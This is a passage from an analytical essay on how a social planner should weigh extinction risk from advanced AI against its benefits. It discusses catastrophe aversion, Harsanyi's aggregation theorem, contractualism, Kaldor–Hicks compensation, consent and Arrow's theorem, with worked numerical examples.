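Fleurbaey argues that if everyone will share the same fate whatever happens, the planner should accept the risks that people would accept for themselves. This is persuasive for a closed group of ten people, but less so for extinction, because the calculation leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

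A prioritarian planner gives extra weight to the welfare of the worst off. *VSL vs. the Social Welfare Function Approach* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) considers whether such a planner would prefer risks to be spread evenly (risk equity) and deaths not to happen together (catastrophe aversion). If the planner adds up each person's weighted welfare, correlation between deaths still makes no difference. A planner who wants to avoid many people dying together must be averse to risk in that total.

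### Do people dislike shared deaths?

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), a paper on whether particle-collider experiments could destroy the Earth, argues that N deaths must be at least N times as bad for society as one death because rational people are risk-averse. But a person's own chance of dying is the same whether or not others die too. Aversion to that risk gives them no reason to think it worse for the deaths to happen together, unless they also care about what happens to everyone else.

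Surveys give little sign that most people are catastrophe-averse. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results on risks to human life. Respondents favoured the more catastrophic distribution in 13 and the less catastrophic one in three, and the other three results were mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67 per cent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20 per cent thought the single accident was worse.

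People's answers depend on how the question is worded. In 1982, Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether to sacrifice one anonymous person or expose 100 people to separate risks of 1 per cent each, and 100 of the 118 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to spread the risk.

Small groups have good reasons to prefer a shared risk. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes. They know one plane is defective, but not which one. Flying together doesn't change each person's chance of surviving, but it leaves almost nobody to mourn the others if they die. This reason also applies to extinction, but a family that dies together leaves a society behind, and most of the surveys involve fewer than 1,000 lives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, by contrast, would give a one-in-a-million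 chance of 200 million deaths priority over 200 certain deaths. He argues that losing two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times as much damage as losing 200 people.

Evolution might explain an instinct against shared risk. Suppose each parent in a simple asexual species has an equal chance of leaving one or four surviving offspring. If the risks are independent, a large population grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation. If all parents share the same luck, the population stays the same size in half the generations and quadruples in the other half, so in the long run it grows by a factor of only 2 per generation. After ten generations, the first population has typically grown about 9,500-fold and the second about 1,000-fold. If the bad outcome were no offspring, a single shared bad generation would end the species.

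Growiec and Prettner apply this reasoning to extinction, drawing on work by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson. Reproduction can make up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone, so natural selection should favour a stronger aversion to shared risks. The surveys don't support this prediction. Neither does an experiment described by Rheinberger and Treich, in which people paid more to insure against separate losses of money than against shared ones. Even if the instinct exists, its evolutionary origin would not make it right, because natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not those descendants have good lives.

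### A planner who is averse to risk in the total

Suppose a planner ranks futures by the expected square root of total welfare. In Jones's case with γ = 2, the future is worth 325 without AI and 350 with infinite consumption. The cutoff falls from 7.1 per cent to 1 − √325/√350, or 3.6 per cent. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff falls from 30 to 17 per cent.

The result depends on what else the total includes. If it includes past lives, and these have already contributed 325, extinction no longer reduces the total to zero, and the cutoff for infinite consumption rises again to 6.1 per cent.

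Bommier and Zuber (2008) recognised in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* that this kind of risk aversion also affects discounting. Distant generations will exist only if humanity lasts a long time, and by then total welfare will already be high. A planner who is averse to risk in total welfare therefore gives less weight to the welfare of distant generations, even without any preference for earlier people.

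Economic data can't easily show how risk-averse the planner should be. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, compare the usual discounted sum, which is neutral to risk in total welfare, with a formula that is averse to it. Both can fit the same economy and interest rate as long as there is no risk of collapse. When there is such a risk, the choice of formula greatly affects how much the planner should do to prevent collapse.

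### Taking the log of population

harsimony builds risk aversion into the number of people instead of total welfare. The aim is to stop the planner from accepting suicidal risks when AI makes the population grow faster. The first version replaces population with its natural logarithm, so going from 4 to 8 billion people adds no more than going from 1 to 2 million.

harsimony justifies the logarithm by the Kelly criterion, a rule that tells gamblers to maximise the expected log of their wealth. With a 60 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet, the rule stakes 20 per cent of the gambler's money. Staking everything on each bet would bring more money on average, but the gambler would sooner or later go broke. A Kelly gambler never stakes everything when there is a chance of losing it, because the log of zero is minus infinity.

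A planner who strictly follows the Kelly criterion would refuse the AI gamble at any risk of extinction, however good the prize. harsimony's planner doesn't refuse, because the post gives extinction a value of zero. Zero is the log of one, so the planner values an empty world the same as a world with one inhabitant. The model therefore lacks the protection against ruin that made the Kelly criterion attractive.

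The post then sets today's population to 1 to simplify the maths, on the grounds that shifting or rescaling a utility function makes no difference. That is true only if the value of extinction shifts by the same amount, but the post leaves that value at zero. Today's world now also has a value of zero, and all the value of the future comes from population growth. If AI raises growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, it doubles the value of the future, so the planner accepts a 50 per cent risk of extinction for the extra people alone.

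The following figures aren't in the post, but they use its formula with a discount rate of 3 per cent:

| How the model treats population | Risk accepted for faster population growth alone |
|---|---|
| Today's population set to 1 | 50% |
| Population counted in billions | 12% |
| Population counted in people | 1.4% |
| Extinction given its true log value | 0% |

The unit used to count people should not affect how much risk they run. If the planner counts all eight billion people, the total cutoff with infinite consumption and γ = 2 is 9.8 per cent, but faster population growth accounts for little of that cutoff.

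harsimony reports a cutoff of 36 per cent for the log model. The printed formula can't produce that number at any discount rate, since with a population of 1 it always gives at least 50 per cent for this change in growth. The 36 per cent must come from different settings, and it isn't good evidence of what a planner with logarithmic preferences would accept.

Restoring minus infinity would leave the planner unable to rank futures. Asteroids and wars could kill everyone even without AI, so every available future would have an expected value of minus infinity. A usable log model needs a finite value for extinction, which the logarithm doesn't supply. The modeller therefore has to decide how bad extinction is, even though the model was supposed to help answer that question.

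Worried that even Kelly is too risky for stock traders, harsimony also tries a curve with a ceiling, like the one Jones uses for consumption. This gives the reported cutoff of 8 per cent. Today's actual population is already so close to the ceiling that extra people add almost nothing, so the required survival chance stays at 92 per cent however fast the population grows. That leaves only the value of infinite consumption, for which Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 7.1 per cent at a 2 per cent discount rate and 8.6 per cent at 3 per cent. The 8 per cent is therefore roughly Jones's original answer for an AI that doesn't lengthen lives.

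Both versions break the equality Jones questioned. If the log planner counts all eight billion people, killing 10 per cent of them reduces the future's expected value by about 0.5 per cent, while a 10 per cent chance of extinction reduces it by 10 per cent. But this planner also thinks that killing 99 per cent of humanity would destroy only a fifth of the value. With a ceiling, killing 99 per cent would destroy almost none of it. A planner can avoid that conclusion by adding up welfare in the ordinary way and letting the population recover, since the deaths then count in full until new people replace the dead.

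### Taking the gamble repeatedly

The contrast between shared and separate deaths grows when the danger returns. After ten disasters that each kill 10 per cent of people, with time to recover in between, there are still eight billion people. Ten gambles with a 10 per cent chance of extinction probably leave nobody. The table shows what happens if the planner accepts the same maximum risk every time:

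| Risk accepted each time | Source of the cutoff | Chance of surviving 3 gambles | Chance of surviving 10 gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | Jones, faster growth only | 86% | 61% |
| 8% | harsimony, population with a ceiling | 78% | 43% |
| 29% | Jones, faster growth and half the mortality | 36% | 3% |
| 36% | harsimony, log of population | 26% | 1% |
| 52% | harsimony, ordinary sum | 11% | 0.06% |

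A lower cutoff only postpones the outcome. Any fixed risk leads to extinction if humanity takes it often enough.

Jones's planner would not reuse the same cutoff, because each success leaves less to gain. Once AI has delivered infinite consumption, the cutoff for a second gamble for more consumption is zero. At γ = 2 with unchanged mortality, no series of gambles can deliver more than infinite consumption does, so the planner never accepts a total risk above 7.1 per cent, the cutoff for a single gamble. If later technologies could abolish death from all other causes, the future could be worth up to 700, and the limit on total risk would rise to 54 per cent.

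This protection requires an upper limit on the value of the future. If each success could double that value, the planner would accept a risk of just under 50 per cent every time, and humanity would almost certainly die out. Population growth can double the value in this way when the sum counts every additional person fully.

harsimony's solution is to make the accepted risk fall exponentially over time, an idea the post credits to Leopold Aschenbrenner. If the first gamble carries a 10 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, humanity has an 81 per cent chance of surviving an endless series. The decline doesn't have to be exponential. Risks of 10 per cent, then a quarter of that, then a ninth, and so on, leave an 84 per cent chance. But a fixed schedule takes no account of what each gamble offers, so it could permit a pointless risk early on and forbid a worthwhile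 one later.

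## Can gains to some people outweigh risks imposed on others?

Extinction would kill everyone, but a successful AI might enrich only some people. Suppose ten people each consume as much as the average American, which gives each of them a flow utility of 6 on the γ = 2 curve. An AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 5 per cent. If it works, the four people who own it will consume ten times as much, and the other six will gain nothing. This example leaves out ordinary growth to keep the arithmetic short.

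| | Flow utility now | If AI works | Expected with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four owners | 6 | 6.9 | 6.555 | +0.555 |
| Each of the other six | 6 | 6 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| All ten together | 60 | 63.6 | 60.42 | +0.42 |

The total rises, so the planner develops the AI. Six of the ten people gain nothing from it and face a 5 per cent chance of dying.

### Harsanyi's case for adding up welfare

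Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, imagined an impartial observer who chooses between societies without knowing which member he will be. The observer follows expected utility theory and has an equal chance of becoming each person, with that person's preferences. When he compares two lives he might lead as the same person, he accepts that person's ranking. Under these assumptions, he values a society by the average of its members' utilities.

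"Utility" here is meant in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's technical sense, as a scale on which a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. If Ann is indifferent between a certain trip to Rome and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of a trip to Japan and a 30 per cent chance of staying home, then Rome lies 70 per cent of the way from staying home to visiting Japan on her scale.

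In the ten-person case, the observer has a 40 per cent chance of being an owner. His expected utility with AI is 0.4 × 6.555 + 0.6 × 5.7 = 6.042, so he accepts the gamble.

*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) reviews several weak points in this argument. Not knowing who you will be might not justify assuming that you are equally likely to be anyone. If observers choose their own probabilities, they will disagree, and one who sees only a 30 per cent chance of being an owner will reject the AI. The observer must also give up his own preferences, which leaves it unclear who is choosing. He also needs some attitude to risk, and impartiality doesn't determine which.

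Harsanyi's second argument needs no such observer. Harsanyi (1955) opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by conceding that the old idea of social welfare as a sum had not survived its critics. His aggregation theorem then derives a sum from three premises that don't mention adding:

- Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory.
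- Society's ranking of gambles does too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

A forum post, *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, illustrates the idea with two people. A coin toss gives one of them a utility of 2 and the other 0. Each person is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed utility of 1, so society must be indifferent between the toss and a world where both have 1. If society doesn't care who gets the 2, the two results are equally good, and each is as good as the toss itself. A world with utilities of 2 and 0 is therefore as good as a world with 1 and 1.

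The assumption that society doesn't care who gets the 2 is an addition to the theorem. Without it, the theorem yields a weighted sum. Making all the weights positive requires a stronger third premise, that society prefers a gamble if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. Unequal weights can reverse the answer. If each of the six non-owners counts twice as much as an owner, the weighted total in the AI case falls from 96 to 94.6.

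The theorem also assumes a fixed population, so it can't show that extra people add to the sum. The post calls the result "total" utilitarianism, but average utilitarianism fits the premises equally well, and Harsanyi preferred it. His theorems therefore don't support risking existing people's lives to create new ones.

They do put pressure on planners who reject the sum. The planner in the previous section who maximises the expected square root of total welfare refuses infinite consumption at a 5 per cent extinction risk. Yet everyone alive would accept that gamble for themselves, since the cutoff for their own remaining years is 8.6 per cent. Anyone who sides with this planner must explain why society should turn down a gamble that every living person prefers. (Concern for later generations is one possible explanation.)

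### Is the theorem about welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the theorem's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Sen wrote that the theorem yields "only linearity". Von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers describe how people rank gambles, not how well their lives go, which is what utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, so people are cautious about gambling with it. Under Harsanyi's premises, society then ranks outcomes by the sum of these square roots. The sum is 7 + 7 = 14 if two people have a welfare of 49 each, and 10 + 3 = 13 if one has 100 and the other has 9. Society prefers the first outcome, although its total welfare is lower (98 instead of 109).

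Jones's planner faces the same problem. The figure v = 6 comes largely from the compensation people demand for taking small risks of death, so flow utility partly measures attitudes to risk. Someone can accept Jones's arithmetic but deny that it measures welfare if they think those attitudes are a poor guide to how much a longer or richer life benefits a person.

In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply formally by imagining a utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, measured independently of gambles, and who extends this ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises. The utilitarian's ranking of outcomes must then match both total welfare and a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If people's welfare can vary independently, the two sums give the same ranking only when each person's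 utility is their welfare converted to another scale, as Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. It follows that anyone else who meets the premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

The argument can also be used against utilitarianism. In the square-root example, suppose a coin toss decides who gets 100 and who gets 9. Both people would rather have 49 for certain, since its square root, 7, is more than the average of 10 and 3. A planner who maximises total welfare picks the toss anyway. A critic can conclude that utilitarians must sometimes overrule a preference that everyone shares, and Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that their result can be avoided by rejecting the premises.

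In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup" because she thinks the dispute is about words. She compares it to asking whether one cube is "twice as big" as another, which could mean twice the width, the surface area or the volume. She argues that talk of welfare before decision theory was similarly vague about the size of differences, and that Harsanyi simply chose one way to make it precise.

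Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers John Broome and Mathias Risse's different defence of Harsanyi. Weymark grants that they identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he doesn't think it is enough for the defence to succeed.

Greaves's reply answers the objection that Harsanyi changed the subject, but it is less useful for persuading people to accept the AI gamble. If several ways of measuring welfare are equally good, and the gamble raises total welfare on one but lowers it on another, the planner needs a reason to use the first measure.

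### Separate persons and utility monsters

John Rawls objects in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person can sensibly endure a painful operation in exchange for years of health, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to society, where one person may suffer and another benefit. In the AI case, the owners' wealth does not compensate the other six for the risk they bear.

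A utilitarian can reply that adding up welfare doesn't require believing that people merge into one, since the aggregation theorem starts from separate people with separate preferences. But the theorem's second premise requires society to rank gambles as a single rational person would, which Rawls's sympathisers have reason to question. Peter Diamond rejected this premise in 1967 because it rules out preferring a fair lottery to giving the prize to someone outright.

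Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but his choosers have no probabilities and choose the principles that make the worst-off position as good as possible. He meant this for the basic institutions of society, not for single policies. Applied to people's prospects, the rule rules out the AI because the worst prospect falls from 6 to 5.7. Applied to final outcomes, it rules out the AI at any risk of extinction if extinction is otherwise impossible. If an asteroid could kill everyone anyway, the worst outcomes are equally bad with or without the AI, so the rule favors neither choice. In 1975, Harsanyi objected that someone who followed such a rule would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash.

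In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to maximizing total welfare by imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more welfare from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism implies that everyone should sacrifice themselves to it.

Whether a rich human could be a utility monster depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ. Suppose only one of the ten people owns the AI, and the extinction risk is still 5 per cent. The other nine each lose 0.3 in expected utility, or 2.7 in total. At γ = 2, the owner's expected gain is at most 0.65, even with infinite consumption, so the planner refuses. At γ = 1 (log utility), the owner's possible gain is unlimited, and the planner accepts if the owner's consumption rises at least 24-fold. With one owner among a hundred people, it would have to rise about 50 trillion-fold, so even log utility leaves little scope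 for a human utility monster in a large population.

Digital minds are better candidates for Nozick's utility monster, since the human ceiling might not apply to them. If a successful AI would have a flow utility of 10,000, a planner who counted that utility would accept a 99.4 per cent chance of killing the ten people. Parfit replied to Nozick that nobody can really imagine such a life, so intuitions about it are unreliable. That is a fair reason to doubt the intuition, but it does not give a reason to let the planner make the trade.

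### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off. They transform each person's welfare before adding it up, for example by taking its square root, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before. They don't object to inequality as such, since a gain to a badly off person counts for more even if nobody is better off.

A prioritarian's verdict on the AI gamble depends on whether the weighting applies to each person's prospects or to outcomes. If it applies to prospects, the gamble raises the score from 24.49 to 24.57 and is worthwhile. If it applies to outcomes, the gamble lowers the score to 23.94, because the owners' gains count for less when they are already well off, while extinction takes everyone down to zero, where each lost unit counts most.

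This result depends heavily on assigning the dead a wellbeing of zero. Someone who dies at 70 after a good life is not badly off over their lifetime, and a prioritarian who looks at whole lives would give most weight to the children, who would lose most of their lives.

### What each person could reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers an alternative to summing gains and losses across people in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his contractualism, whether an action is permissible depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Only individuals' objections count, and many small ones don't add up to a large one. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that he should be rescued, however many viewers would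 be disappointed.

Risk creates a difficulty for this view because a person could object either to a small chance of death or to death itself. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If the doctors choose the second, about a thousand children will probably die, and each death is far worse than a limp. Yet before anyone knows who will die, every child has reason to want the second vaccine.

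Frick defends ex ante contractualism. He judges the policy by each person's prospects and concludes that the doctors may use the second vaccine. If they knew which thousand children it would fail, those children could reject it. He also requires every stage of a plan to be justifiable to each person at that stage. This rules out a lottery that picks someone for a forced medical experiment, even if the lottery improves everyone's prospects, because somebody must later experiment on a known, unwilling victim. Frick does not claim that contractualism covers all of morality, so total welfare can still matter.

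The AI doesn't improve the six non-owners' prospects, so they can object to it. But the owners can object to going without it, and their objection is larger in expected utility (0.555 against 0.3). A contractualist who sides with the six therefore has to hold that a risk of death is a stronger complaint than forgone riches.

A third option, sharing consumption equally after a success, makes the choice easier. Sharing gives each of the ten people 4.6 times today's consumption if AI succeeds, and an expected utility of 6.44. Compared with letting the owners keep everything, it lowers each owner's expected utility by 0.11 and raises each non-owner's by 0.74. The six non-owners can therefore reasonably reject AI without sharing. The utilitarian planner also prefers sharing, since it raises total expected utility from 60.4 to 64.4. The two views disagree about the original gamble only if sharing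 is impossible or the owners refuse.

### Rich people have more to lose

Even if AI raised everyone's consumption by the same percentage, people would disagree about running it. Jones shows this with his simpler model, where the AI should run as long as v(c) is below g/δ. At γ = 2, with 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, someone therefore favours running the AI if

7c − 1 < 10, or c < 11/7 ≈ 1.57.

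In dollars, the dividing line is about $63,000 a year.

| Consumption | Value of a year of life, v | Highest yearly risk accepted for 10% growth | Years of AI wanted at 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ($20,000) | 2.5 | 4% | 11.5 |
| 1 ($40,000) | 6 | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| 1.57 ($63,000) | 10 | 1% | 0 |
| 3 ($120,000) | 20 | 0.5% | 0 |

Poorer people accept more risk because extra consumption benefits them more, not because their lives matter less. People with the same income can also disagree because their attitudes to risk differ. At 1.4 times average consumption, someone with risk aversion of γ = 2 wants the AI to run, while someone with γ = 3 wants it to stop.

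Jones's planner gives everyone the same consumption, which hides disagreement between rich and poor about whether to continue with AI. Suppose nine people consume 2 and one consumes 0.5. Average consumption is 1.85, and a planner who assumes all ten people consume that amount stops the AI. A planner who adds up their actual utilities continues, even though the nine richer people all want to stop. Another year of AI lowers expected flow utility by 0.015 for each of the nine, or 0.135 in total, and raises it by 0.15 for the poor person.

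The example counts against the assumption that summing favours the rich. A prioritarian who weights outcomes by square roots would side with the nine, because the extra weight this gives to everyone's death exceeds the extra weight it gives to the poor person's gain.

But the poor person wants to continue only because the AI is expected to raise their consumption by 10 per cent a year. Assuming the same growth rate for everyone leaves out the possibility that all the growth goes to the owners of AI companies. In that case, a person on $20,000 would face the same risk for no benefit and would want to stop at once.

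### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists often judge a policy by a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do compensate them.

The opening gamble passes easily. Each non-owner needs about 46 per cent more consumption after a success to make up for the 5 per cent risk. For all six, that comes to 2.8 times one person's current consumption, while the owners together gain 36 times one person's current consumption. If the owners pay this compensation, all ten people are better off in expectation. If they don't, the six are worse off, even though the owners could have compensated them.

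The test can also conflict with the planner's ranking by total welfare, because it measures gains and losses in money. In the example with nine rich people and one poor person, another year of AI is worth about $1,500 a year to the poor person, but each rich person would need about $2,400 a year to accept it. The policy therefore fails the test although it raises total welfare.

Money can't compensate for every risk. At γ = 2, no payment can compensate someone with average consumption for an extinction risk above 14.3 per cent. For someone who consumes three times as much, the limit is 4.8 per cent. And the owners can pay only if everyone survives.

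In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) asks what happens when people who might lose from AI can't insure themselves. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and had AI agents produce most of the rest. The model contains a typical household and a group of AI owners. The household can buy shares in listed AI companies, but not founders' stakes or shares in private firms. A sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half, and either the household or the owners may capture the gains.

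In Chen's example, the household starts with 70 per cent of all consumption. There is a 70 per cent chance that the leap goes well for the household and its consumption roughly doubles. Otherwise its share halves and its consumption falls by a quarter. In the bad case the owners gain almost four times what the household loses, so they could easily compensate it, and the development passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. The household still blocks it, even at a cost of 1 per cent of its consumption forever. If it could buy the restricted shares and insure itself fully, it would let development go ahead.

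The veto depends on the household being unusually cautious, with a curvature of 10 in the example. Leaving extinction aside, a household would refuse these odds only if its curvature were above about 5, even if blocking AI were free. At 4, the value Chen uses to price shares, it would favor the leap.

Chen also warns that the general result is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. The model sets the utility of extinction at zero but gives every living person a negative utility, which makes extinction the best possible outcome. The numerical example still works without extinction, but the paper then explains why people might resist losing their livelihoods to AI and doesn't address whether payments could justify a risk to their lives.

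As a remedy, the paper proposes that the government tax the owners after the leap. In a more extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold while the household's consumption halves. A 30 per cent tax on the owners would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27 per cent of the revenue were wasted. Chen suggests designing such transfers in advance. Compensation would then be planned rather than merely possible, but it would still depend on the owners paying the tax once they held most of the world's wealth.

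### Imposing a risk without consent

People constantly impose risks on others without asking. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, and requiring each pedestrian's consent would end driving. Nozick, who held strong views about individual rights, saw that he couldn't forbid every action that might violate one. He considered allowing some risky actions if the people who took them compensated those they harmed. After extinction there is nobody left to compensate, so payment would have to come beforehand or in the outcomes where people survive.

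An expected benefit to each person is a natural substitute for consent. AI with equal sharing provides this benefit by raising everyone's expected utility from 6 to 6.44. Refusing it because one person objects would deprive the other nine of something they want. Doctors reason similarly when they operate on an unconscious patient who would probably have agreed.

Doctors may not operate on a patient who is awake and refuses, even if the operation would lengthen her life on average. She may fear death more than most people do or care about something the doctor hasn't considered, and the decision is hers. The planner's figure of 6.44 is likewise based on one curve for everyone and one estimate of the risk, which people may dispute, and it leaves out any wish for humanity to survive. An expected benefit on the planner's scale is therefore weak evidence that a particular person would agree to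 the risk, and adults can be asked whether they do.

Developing AI differs from surgery because nobody can opt out of the risk of extinction. A patient who refuses an operation leaves other patients free to have theirs. If one person's refusal stops AI, someone with an incurable disease may lose their only chance of a cure. If it doesn't, the person who refused bears the risk anyway. Requiring unanimous consent to develop AI but not to stop it assumes that exposing people to danger needs more justification than failing to help them, which many people believe but a utilitarian planner does not.

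Requiring only a solid majority, as Häggström does, avoids the deadlock. But a vote lets most people impose a risk on the rest, and children and future generations have no vote. Whether a vote would entitle a government to act is a further question. A vote would stop the AI in the example with nine rich people and one poor person, and also in the opening gamble, by six to four. It would let the AI run in a world where most people consumed less than $63,000 a year and expected to share in the growth.

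In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a condition that falls between requiring each person's consent and adding up gains and losses as the planner does. He argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because the people at risk from cars also benefit from transport, deliveries and ambulances. The opening gamble doesn't meet it, since six people would bear a risk solely for the benefit of four. AI whose gains are shared might meet it, if the sharing arrangements are in place and enforceable before the launch. A promise to work them out later would leave the six relying on the owners' goodwill.

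## Whose values and whose probabilities does the planner use?

The people the planner decides for want different things, and they disagree about how dangerous AI is. To choose for all of them, the planner needs one ranking of outcomes and one probability of extinction.

### From many rankings to one

Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies: building advanced AI now, pausing for ten years, and banning it forever.

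- Optimists prefer building to pausing, and pausing to a ban.
- Cautious people prefer pausing to a ban, and a ban to building.
- Opponents most want a ban, but would rather build now than pause, because they expect a pause to let less careful developers catch up.

Two of the three groups prefer building to pausing, two prefer pausing to a ban, and two prefer a ban to building. Majority preferences are therefore circular, so whichever policy the planner picks, two-thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative.

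Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules run into trouble too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions he imposed on any method of turning individual rankings into a social one:

- Social ordering: the method ranks the options from better to worse, without cycles.
- Unrestricted domain: it works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
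- Non-dictatorship: society's ranking doesn't always follow the strict preferences of one particular person.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

With three or more options and a finite number of people, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the first, and points systems fail the last. For example, suppose three of five people rank building first, pausing second and a ban third, while the other two rank pausing first, a ban second and building third. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, pausing beats building by 7 to 6. If those two people then decide that a ban is worse than building, building wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about building versus pausing.

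*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats the first four of Arrow's axioms as minimum requirements for a rational, benevolent and impartial planner. It also discusses choosing between two options for five kindergarten children, and reports the economist David Pearce's conclusion that the planner needs to know more than which option each child prefers. For example, three children might slightly prefer the zoo to the park while the other two are terrified of animals.

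### Comparing welfare between people

A utilitarian planner escapes Arrow's theorem by using information that his conditions exclude, namely how much better or worse off each policy makes people. Suppose a typical member of each group would have this much welfare:

| Group | Build now | Pause | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Cautious people | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Opponents | 4 | 0 | 10 |
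| Total | 14 | 18 | 19 |

The ban has the highest total. But doubling all the optimists' numbers would make the totals 24, 26 and 19, and the pause would win, even though the optimists would still rank the policies in the same order and make the same choices between gambles. The planner therefore has to know whether 10 for an optimist is as much welfare as 10 for an opponent. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless the planner can also compare those strengths between people.

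Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*), a view he took over from economists such as Vilfredo Pareto and Lionel Robbins. If he was right, Jones's sum of welfare has no meaning either, because it relies on such comparisons.

Arrow's view is hard to reconcile with everyday judgements about welfare. A nurse who treats a crushed leg before a sprained finger is comparing two people's welfare, and few would call the comparison meaningless. People have similar bodies and react similarly to pain, hunger and bereavement, so one person's behaviour is some evidence of how another would feel. Sen argued that a planner who ranks alternatives by social welfare may be justified in using such information. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* defends using it even in voting theory,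 where economists have been especially reluctant to do so.

The nurse, however, only needs to know which injury is worse, whereas the planner needs an exchange rate, such as how many people's modest gains in income outweigh one person's lost decade of life. Everyday evidence is much less precise about that. Jones avoids the problem by giving everyone the same utility function. Another shortcut is relative utilitarianism, which *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) combines with averaged beliefs. It rescales each person's utility so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. If the worst outcome for one person is dying for lack of an AI-designed drug, and the worst for another is being annoyed by chatbots, the first then counts as having no more at stake than the second.

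A common scale still wouldn't settle how the planner should treat population. Growiec and Prettner write a general welfare function that multiplies each moment's welfare by N^ν, where N is the number of people and ν lies between 0 and 1. Total utilitarians set ν to 1 and average utilitarians set it to 0. In Jones's case with γ = 2, infinite consumption and half the mortality, the risk cutoff is 30 per cent at ν = 1, 19 per cent at ν = 0.5 and 7 per cent at ν = 0. Measuring people's welfare couldn't determine the right value of ν. Growiec and Prettner conclude that whatever parameters an AI uses to run the world on humanity's behalf, they will differ from those of some of the people it serves.

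Some people also object to counting certain preferences at all. *Aggregating Wrong Preferences* (Segal and Zhou, 2026) studies individuals who don't want society to aggregate their preferences with ones they regard as harmful or immoral. A wish for human extinction is an obvious example of such a preference. A planner who leaves it out makes a moral judgement before adding anything up.

### Agreement for different reasons

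Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare takes it for granted that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose instead that two equally large groups disagree about AI, and that declining it is worth 0 to both. Group A puts the risk of disaster at 1 per cent, gains 1 if AI goes well and loses 50 if it doesn't. Group B puts the risk at 25 per cent, gains 1 and loses 2. Both approve:

A: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

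B: 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25

A planner who averages the beliefs puts the risk at 13 per cent. Summed over the groups, success is worth 2 and disaster costs 52, so the planner expects

0.87 × 2 − 0.13 × 52 = −5.02

and rejects a policy that everybody wants.

The reason becomes clear if one works out what each group would expect from AI at the other group's probability:

| | At a 1% risk | At a 25% risk |
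|---|---|---|
| Group A's gains and losses | 0.49 | −11.75 |
| Group B's gains and losses | 0.97 | 0.25 |

Each group considers only its own values and probabilities, which give 0.49 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B. The planner uses all four combinations, giving each half weight, and the −11.75 outweighs the other three. It combines the large loss that Group A could suffer but thinks unlikely with the probability from Group B, which thinks a loss fairly likely but wouldn't lose much itself.

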